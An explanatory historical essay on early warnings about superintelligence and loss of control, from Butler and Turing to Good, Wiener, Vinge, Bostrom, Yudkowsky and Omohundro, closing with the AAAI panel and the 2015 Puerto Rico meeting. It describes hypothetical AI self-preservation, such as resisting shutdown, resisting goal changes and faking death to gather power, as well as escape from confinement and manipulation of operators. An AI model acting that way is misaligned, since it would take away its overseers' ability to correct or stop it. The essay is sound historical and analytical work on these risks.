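# Early warnings about advanced AI, and whether physicists and other scientists should have acted on them sooner

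## What does it mean to say that the warnings came early and the experts late?

Warnings that machines might outthink people and escape their control are much older than research on how to prevent it. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing, whose work in the 1930s underlies the general-purpose computer, gave a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester. He concluded that "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas on the subject). Academics discussed each week's talk on air, and the regulars included a professor of mathematics and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, according to the modern introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*. Organised research on preventing machines from taking control began only around 2000, and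 it entered mainstream AI research in the mid-2010s.

Some people respond to this half-century gap by arguing that scientists should have acted sooner. They often mention physicists, because some physicists had already faced a comparable danger in the atomic bomb. Whether the criticism is fair depends a good deal on what counts as a warning and what counts as acting.

### The terms

A *superintelligence* is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the word in roughly this sense in 1998. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) notes that he deliberately left open how anyone would build one. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, had already written of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. He argued that such a machine could design better machines,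 which could design better ones still, and called this runaway improvement an *intelligence explosion*.

*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect an AI system. Official definitions differ on how final that state has to be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in the safety-engineering study *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, requires that the system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A system that resisted its operators for an afternoon would meet only the European definition. The review also sets aside "passive" loss of control, the subject of some of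 the early warnings, in which people rely on machines for so many decisions that they no longer direct events.

*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but control could also be lost without it, since a person could order a perfectly obedient system to undermine everyone else's control. The term is recent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, turned to the problem between 2000 and 2003, and by MIRI's account the term came more than a decade later. Readers who find "alignment" in Turing or Good are therefore applying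 a later term to their ideas.

*Existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Loss of control would not necessarily cause either, and experts disagree about whether it plausibly could.

In the comparison with the atomic bomb, *fission* means the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, which releases energy and neutrons. In a *chain reaction*, neutrons from one nuclear reaction set off further reactions.

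### The field that the warnings were about

AI became a research field under that name in the summer of 1956, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester organised a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Results fell short of the early promises, and funders pulled back in the mid-1970s and again around 1990, in slumps known as AI winters. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks (computing systems loosely modelled on the brain) on large amounts of data, changed this. From 2012 these networks excelled at image recognition, then at Atari games and Go. Burden and colleagues reproduce figures showing that the computation behind leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, then roughly every six months until about 2015. Language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, proved able to handle many tasks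 they had not been specifically trained for, and developers have since used them to build agents that plan and carry out work on a computer. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that existing systems showed early signs of the capabilities that loss of control would require, but at levels too low to cause it. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems were an imminent concern, and named Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with frontier-level skill at attacking computer systems, as one to watch continuously.

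### Five degrees of attention

An *early warning* is a public statement that a technology may cause grave harm, made before most specialists in it treat the harm as a serious question. *Expert attention* begins when specialists do sustained work on the dangers; mentioning them is not enough. Nothing in either definition requires the warning to be correct. Between a passing comment and a settled field of research there are at least five degrees:

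1. **A remark.** Someone says in public that the harm could happen, with little support.
2. **A developed argument.** Someone sets out how it would happen, in enough detail for a critic to attack a particular step.
3. **A call for research.** Someone asks other people to work on it.
4. **A funded programme.** People work on it for years, with money set aside for the purpose.
5. **Acceptance by most specialists.** The people who build the technology regard the harm as a serious question, whether or not they think it likely.

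If a remark counts as a warning, Muehlhauser's timeline dates the first warning about a machine takeover to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". This date is open to argument. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* classifies the whole period before 1950 as one of fictional portrayals, and if the remark must come from a scientist familiar with computers, Turing's in 1951 is a better candidate.

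A developed argument is harder to date because arguments develop in stages. John von Neumann, another mathematician and a pioneer of computer design, suggested in 1949 that above a certain level of complexity machines could produce successors more complex than themselves. Good went further in 1959, arguing that people could use a sufficiently good machine to design a better one, that the result would be an "explosion", and that whether it ended in utopia or extermination would depend on the machines' aims. Because Good set out the steps of a mechanism, 1959 is a reasonable date for the developed argument, six years before the paper people usually cite.

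In 1970, Good called for research. He wrote that he hoped for a thorough discussion of "the implications and the safeguards" by 1980, and he proposed that people start an association for this purpose.

The start of the funded programme is hard to date exactly. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, on 27 July 2000. But MIRI describes its original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky came to see the alignment problem over the following three years. The founders already had some concern for the AI's goals, since their stated purpose was to create a "Friendly" self-improving AI, and by June 2001 the institute had published a long document on how to do it. So 2000 is slightly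 early as a date for organised research on the danger, and 2001 or 2003 would be as easy to defend. On any of these dates, the institute was a small charity funded by donations, and AI researchers at large had no such programme.

There is no agreed date at which most specialists accepted the warnings. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the subject caused concern in some quarters and was "ignored or considered science fiction" in others. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites that statement and a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association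 for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to answer the AI Impacts survey because many of its questions took the existential-risk perspective. In the study behind Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers could describe their worries in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk as the greatest.

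These results are compatible, because a person can put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and still worry more about misinformation next year. Acceptance had arguably arrived by 2023 if it means that specialists treat the harm as a serious question, but it has not arrived if it means that the harm is their chief concern.

The length of the delay depends on these choices. The founding of the institute came 137 years after Butler's remark, 49 years after Turing's talk, and 30 years after Good's call for an association. Critics of the scientists will be tempted to cite the longer intervals, and defenders the shortest. Any comparison between technologies has the same problem. Comparing a physicist's first speculation about atomic energy with the first funded work on AI safety means comparing a remark with a programme, and the choice of dates will produce an apparent difference in foresight.

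"Late" is also ambiguous. It can mean that experts responded long after the warnings, or that they responded when too little time remained to deal with the danger. MIRI holds that the second has happened, and that the alignment problem is not on track to be solved before companies build smarter-than-human AI. Others think an AI catastrophe is implausible. If they are right, nobody was late in the second sense, even if experts took decades to respond to the warnings.

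### Outsiders and founders

Some early warnings came from *outsiders*, people who warn about a technology without belonging to the research community that builds it. Butler, who was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote his essay, was one. Turing was not, so this history is more than a story of experts ignoring outsiders. When he spoke in 1951, there was no AI community for him to stand outside of. The Dartmouth workshop was still five years away, and although he died two years before it, he did as much as anyone to make the field possible. His views put him in a minority among his peers, but he still had standing with them. In another BBC talk that May, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), he said that most scientists probably regarded the phrase "mechanical brains" as a newspaper stunt.

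Minsky, who helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, is an even clearer case. *History of AI Risk Thought*, a short summary by pedrochaves based on Muehlhauser's work, credits him with worrying in 1984 that people might struggle to make AI do what they want because they express their desires badly. That worry is close to what researchers now call alignment, and it came from one of the most senior people in the field.

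Being an outsider is a matter of degree, and a person can be an insider in one respect and an outsider in another. Good was a mathematician and statistician whose connection with computing went back to the war. Von Neumann worked on both the atomic bomb and computers, so he could be counted with the physicists and their wartime colleagues or with the computer scientists. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were considerably further from the laboratories where people were building AI systems. Because some of the warnings came from founders of the field, a failure to listen to outsiders can't fully explain why so little was done. To assign blame, we also need to know why researchers, sometimes including those who gave the warnings, did so little about a danger their own colleagues had described.

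### The claim in four premises

The claim that scientists should have acted sooner needs four premises.

1. **The danger was foreseeable.** A well-informed person at the time, without hindsight, had good enough reason to take it seriously. It does not suffice that somebody predicted it, because somebody predicts almost everything.
2. **Useful work was possible.** Research or institution-building at that date would have reduced the danger, or would have left later researchers better placed to reduce it.
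3. **The people named could have done it.** Physicists, or whichever scientists the claim is about, had the skills, standing and resources that the work required, or could have acquired them.
4. **It was worth what they would have given up.** The same people could have spent those years on their own science, or on dangers that were already in front of them, such as nuclear war.

All four have to hold for the same people at the same date. Someone might think that the danger was visible in 1951 but that nobody could have done anything useful about it until much later. On that view, the claim is false of Turing's listeners but may be true of scientists in 2005. The claim that earlier work would have helped is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if people had acted differently, and evidence bears on it at least indirectly. Whether physicists in particular were responsible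 for doing that work is a moral question. Earlier work might have helped a great deal without being any physicist's responsibility, and physicists might have had a duty to investigate even if they would have found nothing.

The size of the sacrifice in the fourth premise depends on how much attention the experts should have given the warnings. A public remark takes an afternoon, while a funded programme takes *person-years*, each the work of one researcher for one year. A smaller effort is easier to justify, but it is harder to believe that it would have been useful. Good's call for an association, for example, took him a few lines, and at least two decades passed without one.

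## Who warned about thinking machines before 2010, and what did they argue?

A full argument that machines might take control has to cover how machines would come to outthink people, why they would then do things people do not want, and why people could not stop them. Most early writers who warned about machines explained only one or two of these. By 1970, I. J. Good had said something about each, but nobody worked out in detail why a machine would do harm until the 2000s.

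### Butler and Turing

Samuel Butler's essay *Darwin among the Machines* appeared in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machines as a new kind of life whose evolution was driven by people. People fuel machines, repair them and build each generation better than the last, and Butler thought they were also giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would serve as an intellect. He expected people eventually to be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. In his account, people lose control because they come to depend on machines, which need not be hostile or even conscious. He called for people to destroy every machine immediately, and added that if they found they could not, their servitude had already begun.

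It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. The essay was partly a satire on Darwinism, and he later worked the idea into a comic novel, *Erewhon* (1872). *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, counts him among the fiction writers who first recognised the danger.

The weak point in the argument is the comparison with evolution. A wild species spreads if it reproduces well, even if it harms other species, but machines spread only if people decide to build them. Butler needed to explain what would force people to keep building machines that were displacing them. Cade described such a force in 1966, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Cade argued that a government gets poor advice from its thinking machine if it restricts what the machine can know, but in effect surrenders control to the machine if it lifts the restrictions. Yet any nation that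 declines to build one risks domination by a nation that does, so somebody will eventually build one.

Turing cited *Erewhon* in the 1951 talk in which he expected machines to take control. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers, because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. His argument was mostly about ability, and he did not explain what goals the machines would have or why people would give way. In the other talk, that May, he granted that people might keep machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said they should still feel greatly humbled. He compared the prospect to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, though he thought the danger from machines was much closer. He said that if it happened at all, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years. He asked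 nobody to take precautions. He expected intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they would have plenty to do trying to keep up.

Some scholars doubt that Turing was issuing a warning. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in "Mocking AI Panic" (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), reads the talks as "gentle mockery" of people who feared runaway machines, though she allows that the humour had a serious edge. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the closing vision "comic-strip stuff". Some evidence supports them. Turing was borrowing from a satirist, he used the pig and the rat to deflate his listeners, and a friend remembered that he often mixed joking and seriousness. When he gave the talk on machines taking control, the programme's regular panellists also included Max Newman and Peter Hilton, who had worked with him at Bletchley Park and would have known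 his manner.

But he had been making related claims in serious settings for years. In 1947 he told the London Mathematical Society that the computer would in time take over the work of both its "masters", who wrote its instructions, and its "servants", who fed it cards. The first objection to intelligent machinery listed in his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory is people's unwillingness to admit that they could have intellectual rivals. In 1950, in the philosophy journal *Mind*, he answered people who hoped that machines could not think because the consequences would be too dreadful. He most likely believed machines could overtake people and was making fun of those who could not bear the idea. It is less certain that he thought a takeover would be bad. In the May talk he did call it a danger that could "give us anxiety", which is enough to make the talk a mild early warning.

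### Von Neumann, as Ulam remembered him

Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician who had worked with von Neumann at Los Alamos, published a tribute to him in 1958, the year after von Neumann died. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

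This is weak evidence of an early warning about a technological singularity, though people often cite it as the first. It is a single sentence, written from memory, about a conversation. It concerns technology in general and mentions no harm or need for action. Von Neumann's own lectures of 1948 and 1949 are more useful. In them he argued that machines above a certain level of complexity can build more complex successors. He offered this as a point in the theory of automata and did not present it as a danger. If he was right, nothing in principle prevents a machine from improving on itself.

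### Wiener's learning machines

Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He thought he had a duty to speak out. In a 1956 autobiography, which IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes, he recalled deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the possibilities and dangers of the new techniques.

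His worries changed over time. In 1950 he feared that one group might use machines to increase its control over everyone else, though he thought the machines were "helpless by themselves" (quoted in *The history of digital ethics*, 2025). An essay he drafted for the New York Times in 1949 came closer to his later view. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he predicted in it that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to have asked. The newspaper's editor rejected the draft.

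He gave the full argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener began with a comforting belief that he wanted readers to give up, that nothing can come out of a machine which people have not put into it. His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple game-playing machine gives each possible move a score by adding up several factors, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, with a fixed weight for each factor:

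score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A game-playing machine measures several factors and gives each one a weight. A learning machine also reviews the record of past games and changes the weights to those that best match the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines could beat the people who had programmed them. The programmers had chosen the factors, but not the final weights or the resulting tactics.

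Wiener said that such machines had therefore escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. This is true only in a narrow sense, because a programmer who loses to a machine at checkers can still switch it off. Wiener needed his other two points, about speed and purpose, to show that a surprising machine could also be dangerous.

Wiener argued that a machine's speed matters because a person can stop it only if they know in time that they should. People may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but they may not understand it until long after the machine has finished. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. Likewise, an operator with a working off switch may not know when to use it. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt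 its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that it should have stopped six months earlier.

The factory also illustrates the point about purpose, because it does exactly what its owner specified but not what the owner wanted. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in fairy tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

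His most serious example was nuclear war. A machine that controlled nuclear weapons would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by the rules in a way that destroyed the country. Modern researchers have the same concern about reward functions, the scores they use to train AI systems.

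Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be intelligent and subservient. He thought nobody could be completely both, and argued that a clever Greek slave must often have controlled his less intelligent Roman master. He had opened the article by criticising people who dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might take control, and he later wrote that this catastrophe would come nearer as machines improved. The analogy supports this much less than he wanted, because the Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener did not say where a machine would get any.

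He asked only that scientists keep re-examining whether their work served the ends they cared about, stop assuming that faster progress was always better, and use their full imagination to work out where new powers might lead. He did not propose an institution or a line of research.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the company's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply, in which he argues that a machine "is not a genie". He says it has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces nothing that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer supplied. In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human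 will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. The press covered both men, and Freethink reproduces some of the clippings, including one headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil" and another reporting that IBM experts saw no threat.

Samuel was right that Wiener had not shown how a machine could acquire a will. That defeats Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves, and it was a fair answer to anyone who thought the computers of 1960 might rebel. But it does not answer Wiener's example of the bottle factory, because the factory ruins its owner without having a will.

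Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in is true if it means that the program and its inputs determine the output, but people can determine an output without foreseeing it. If the claim means that the programmer foresaw or intended the output, Samuel's own checkers program is a counterexample. Researchers at the time valued learning machines partly because they did unforeseen things. Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, argues that early work on pattern recognition often justified machine learning by its perceived capacity for "originality".

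Samuel and Wiener disagreed less about purpose than they seemed to. Samuel said that a machine acts on the programmer's intentions "as specified in advance", and Wiener's complaint was that people specify their intentions badly. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are also open to criticism, because a programmer may approve of a goal without considering what a machine would have to do to reach it. Samuel's final dilemma is weaker still, because many scientists and philosophers accept that human thought is mechanical in the relevant sense, and Turing took the possibility seriously.

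Wiener's point about speed needs a qualification that Samuel could have raised. People safely use many devices that act faster than they do. A fuse cuts off a current before anyone could notice the fault, because an engineer worked out in advance which condition was dangerous. Wiener's argument therefore holds only when nobody knows beforehand which condition should make the machine stop.

Samuel did not change his mind, and in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject neither a myth nor a threat to man. Samuel (1981) returned to the quarrel in comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on a 1952 essay by Wiener. Wiener had been calm about computers in that essay because he thought that they would always be far simpler than brains and that their only dangers came from human stupidity. Samuel agreed about the stupidity, accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession"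 with automation, and judged his fears largely unjustified. But he also conceded that Wiener's main reason for calm had weakened, because the gap in complexity had narrowed greatly and computers had excelled at the information processing that Wiener had thought beyond them. He thought that Wiener would have become even more obsessed if he had foreseen this.

Muehlhauser's timeline lists neither article. When a reader complained that the timeline left out the sceptics, Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993. Samuel had criticised the idea of machines with wills of their own, but he was not responding to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Good had published only the year before.

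### Good's intelligence explosion

Good set out the idea in 1959, came back to it in 1962, and gave the best-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument of 1965 runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
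3. Those machines could design better ones still, and the process would continue as an "intelligence explosion".
4. Human intelligence would fall far behind.

The second step follows from the definition. The third needs a further assumption, because each machine might improve on the last by less and less. If each machine designs a successor 10% better at design than itself, then after 25 generations the latest machine is almost 11 times as good as the first. But if the improvements halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Good assumed something like the first case. He may have been right, but this doesn't follow from his definition or from von Neumann's threshold. The explosion also depends on how long each generation takes to design and build.

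In 1959 Good said that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1965 he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty, because a machine that helped people to control it would already be cooperative, and Good did not explain how to make it so. In the same paper he wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He therefore argued for haste as well as caution, and a reader in 1965 could reasonably have concluded that the urgent task was to build the machine.

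I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

By 1970 Good was more worried about control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his reply to people who proposed simply switching off the power. He argued that they might fail to do so because the machine could recommend its own operators, have them paid well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could later replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed, then imprisoned. He concluded that people should keep an eye on the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians. He thought the subject worth raising, and an association worth starting, even if an early ultraintelligent machine was unlikely, because the effects would be so large.

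I. J. Good had not found a solution by 1982, when he noted that philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years. He suggested that one option was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it. His 1965 proviso, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, would still apply, because people would need reason to trust its answer.

Good turned gloomy in the 1990s. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), James Barrat quotes a 1998 autobiographical note in which Good, writing in the third person, recalled his line about the survival of man and suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings. Cade had described the same competition in 1966, but Good's 1965 argument about an intelligence explosion did not depend on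 it.

### From Weizenbaum to Joy

Several computer scientists made related remarks in the following decades. Edward Fredkin, a former head of MIT's computing laboratory, told the writer Pamela McCorduck in the 1970s that it would be very hard to keep a machine as a slave if it were a million times smarter than oneself. In 1984, Minsky repeated Wiener's point about purpose when he worried about badly expressed wishes. The novelist Jack Williamson had made the same point before either of them in *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in everything people do and lobotomise those who resist.

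Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, feared that people would hand over to computers judgements that only people should make. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions, and it disturbed him that people confided in it. His *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can, particularly those that call for compassion or wisdom. He did not fear that machines would seize control, and the danger he described could arise with machines far less intelligent than their users, so histories that list him with Good as a prophet of superintelligence are mistaken.

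The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines threatened human existence, but recommended going ahead anyway. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his argument that a growing and diverse culture has a better chance against other disasters, such as an asteroid or a deadly virus. Someone could therefore accept the warning in full and still reject the slower pace it seems to imply.

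In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. His best new argument was that such a machine would be hard to confine. Vinge argued that a prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly could surely, over a few years of the prisoner's time, come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set the prisoner free. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the jailers. Vinge took Wiener's mismatch of speed and added a machine that wants to escape. His argument also assumes that the jailers act on the advice. They would be safer if they ignored everything the prisoner said, but then they would have little reason to keep such a prisoner. Vinge hoped that people might instead use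 computers to amplify human intelligence, though he did not think this safe either.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, reached a much larger audience with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves, so that one mistake or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. He thought that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough to make intelligent robots possible. His remedy, which he called relinquishment, was for scientists to give up research into the most dangerous technologies and for governments to verify that they had. Like Butler, Joy wanted people to do without the machines, but by treaty rather than war. The article's breadth got it attention but made it less useful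 to AI researchers, because Joy wrote little about what would make an intelligent machine safe.

### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro

More discussion was going on by then than publication dates suggest. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the extropians mailing list, begun in 1991, carried hundreds of exchanges on these questions, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed some of the ideas in print. *TASRA* puts Hibbard (2001) at the start of this century's work on existential risk from superintelligent machines, ahead of Yudkowsky.

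The newer writers mainly added an explanation of why a machine without malice might do enormous harm. Bostrom, a philosopher, had argued in 1998 that superintelligence was likely within the first third of the twenty-first century. In 2003 he gave the example of a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, except that the machine is clever enough to prevent its owner from stopping production. Bostrom wanted more research on existential risks, and for governments and funders to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

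In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky warned against imagining an AI as a person. An AI need not hate people to destroy them, he wrote, since they are made of atoms that it could use for something else. He wanted researchers to work out how to give a machine a stable and benevolent goal before anyone built one that could improve itself. The Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded in 2000, existed largely to do that work. His request was more specific than Wiener's or even Good's, because he named a technical problem and the stage of development by which people had to solve it.

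Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had trained in physics, gave the most general version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a machine that plans ahead to achieve almost any goal, such as winning at chess, has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then achieve the goal less well. More computing power and money would usually help it, so it has a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a machine that no longer tries to win at chess will win fewer games. Nobody has to program these aims, because they follow from the goal and the planning. Samuel called such aims subsidiary intentions, and Omohundro would reply to him that they can include resisting the programmer. Fiction had again described the pattern earlier, and Muehlhauser's timeline finds it in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence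 of P-1* (1977), in which a computer program fakes its own death so that it can gather power in secret.

The argument applies only to machines that consistently pursue a goal over time and consider a wide range of ways to reach it, and critics can attack that condition. A chess program that considers only moves on the board would not act to protect its power supply. In 2008 it was an open question whether useful AI systems would have to plan more broadly than that. Omohundro thought that a machine would act on these drives unless its designers explicitly counteracted them, and he asked designers to do so.

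### Which forecasts failed?

Good's forecast for the twentieth century failed. So did one that *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, although Minsky disputed the quotation. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023 without a superintelligence, but he had predicted only that we would have the means to create one by then. He also said he would be surprised if one arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so that part of his forecast is still open. Bostrom's forecast runs until about 2033. Wiener refused to predict when a machine would play master-level chess but passed on his friends' guess of 10 to 25 years, which was about right, since the chess computer Belle earned a master's title in 1983.

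Good's timetable gave people in 1965 a reason for urgency that turned out to be mistaken, which affects how much a sensible reader should have done at the time. The missed date does not refute the mechanism behind his prediction.

Mathematicians were the largest group to give these warnings, and none of the people who gave them was primarily a working physicist. The physicists Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek made their best-known joint appeal only in 2014.

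| Author | Profession | Year | How the harm would come about | Forecast date | What the author asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Writer and sheep farmer | 1863 | People come to depend on machines that evolve past them | "In the course of ages" | Destroy all machines |
| Turing | Mathematician | 1951 | Machines learn, outstrip people and take control | Within a thousand years, if at all (open) | No precautions |
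| Von Neumann, as Ulam reported | Mathematician | 1958 | Accelerating technology ends human affairs as we know them | None | Nothing |
| Wiener | Mathematician | 1960 | Fast learning machines pursue a badly specified purpose | None of his own | Scientists should keep examining where their work leads |
| Good | Mathematician and statistician | 1959–1970 | Machines design better machines, and outwit people who try to switch them off | Before 2000 (**failed**) | An association to study implications and safeguards |
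| Weizenbaum | Computer scientist | 1976 | People hand over judgements that need human wisdom | None | Keep computers out of such tasks |
| Minsky | Computer scientist | 1984 | Machines carry out badly expressed wishes | 1973–1978, in a disputed 1970 quotation (**failed**) | Nothing specific |
| Moravec | Roboticist | 1988 | Machines outcompete people | None in the passage quoted | Go ahead, to survive other dangers |
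| Vinge | Mathematician and novelist | 1993 | Superhuman machines escape confinement | Means by 2023 (**missed or arguable**); arrival 2005–2030 (open) | Explore amplifying human intelligence |
| Joy | Computer scientist | 2000 | Robots and other technologies copy themselves out of control | Sufficient computing power by 2030 (open) | Give up the most dangerous research |
| Bostrom | Philosopher | 1998–2003 | A superintelligence pursues a trivial goal without limit | By about 2033 (open) | Research existential risks and put protective technologies first |
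| Yudkowsky | Independent AI researcher | 2001–2008 | A self-improving AI is indifferent to people | None in the 2008 chapter | Solve the problem of benevolent goals first |
| Omohundro | Computer scientist | 2008 | Almost any goal gives a planning machine reason to resist people and gather resources | None | Design machines to counteract these drives |

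## Why did AI researchers take up the warnings so late, and what changed?

In 2008, AI researchers formally considered whether people might lose control of machines, nearly half a century after Samuel told readers of *Science* that a machine has no will. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Thomas Dietterich, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni. They corresponded for several months and met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

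### From Asilomar to Puerto Rico

The panel's co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The co-chairs associated these fears with lay people, futurists and science fiction. The members who studied the question suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. They also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

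These recommendations do not fit together well. If researchers had not yet defined an intelligence explosion well enough to study it, they had little basis for assuring the public that one was unlikely. The panel was calm mostly because progress in the field had been slow. Horvitz and Selman described that progress as "relatively graceful" and noted that AI scientists openly called it disappointing.

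Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the study of that name, a long-running series of reviews of AI and its effects, to the panel's discussions in 2008–09. But the next push came from individuals. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013. In April 2014 he joined Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek in their appeal. A few months later Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that a machine cleverer than people would be very hard to control. Many AI researchers criticised the book, and some dismissed it as philosophy.

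In January 2015 the two sides met in Puerto Rico. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers included Horvitz, Selman, Russell and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. They kept the press out and banned sharing a speaker's remarks without permission. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Vinge and at least five members of the AAAI panel attended.

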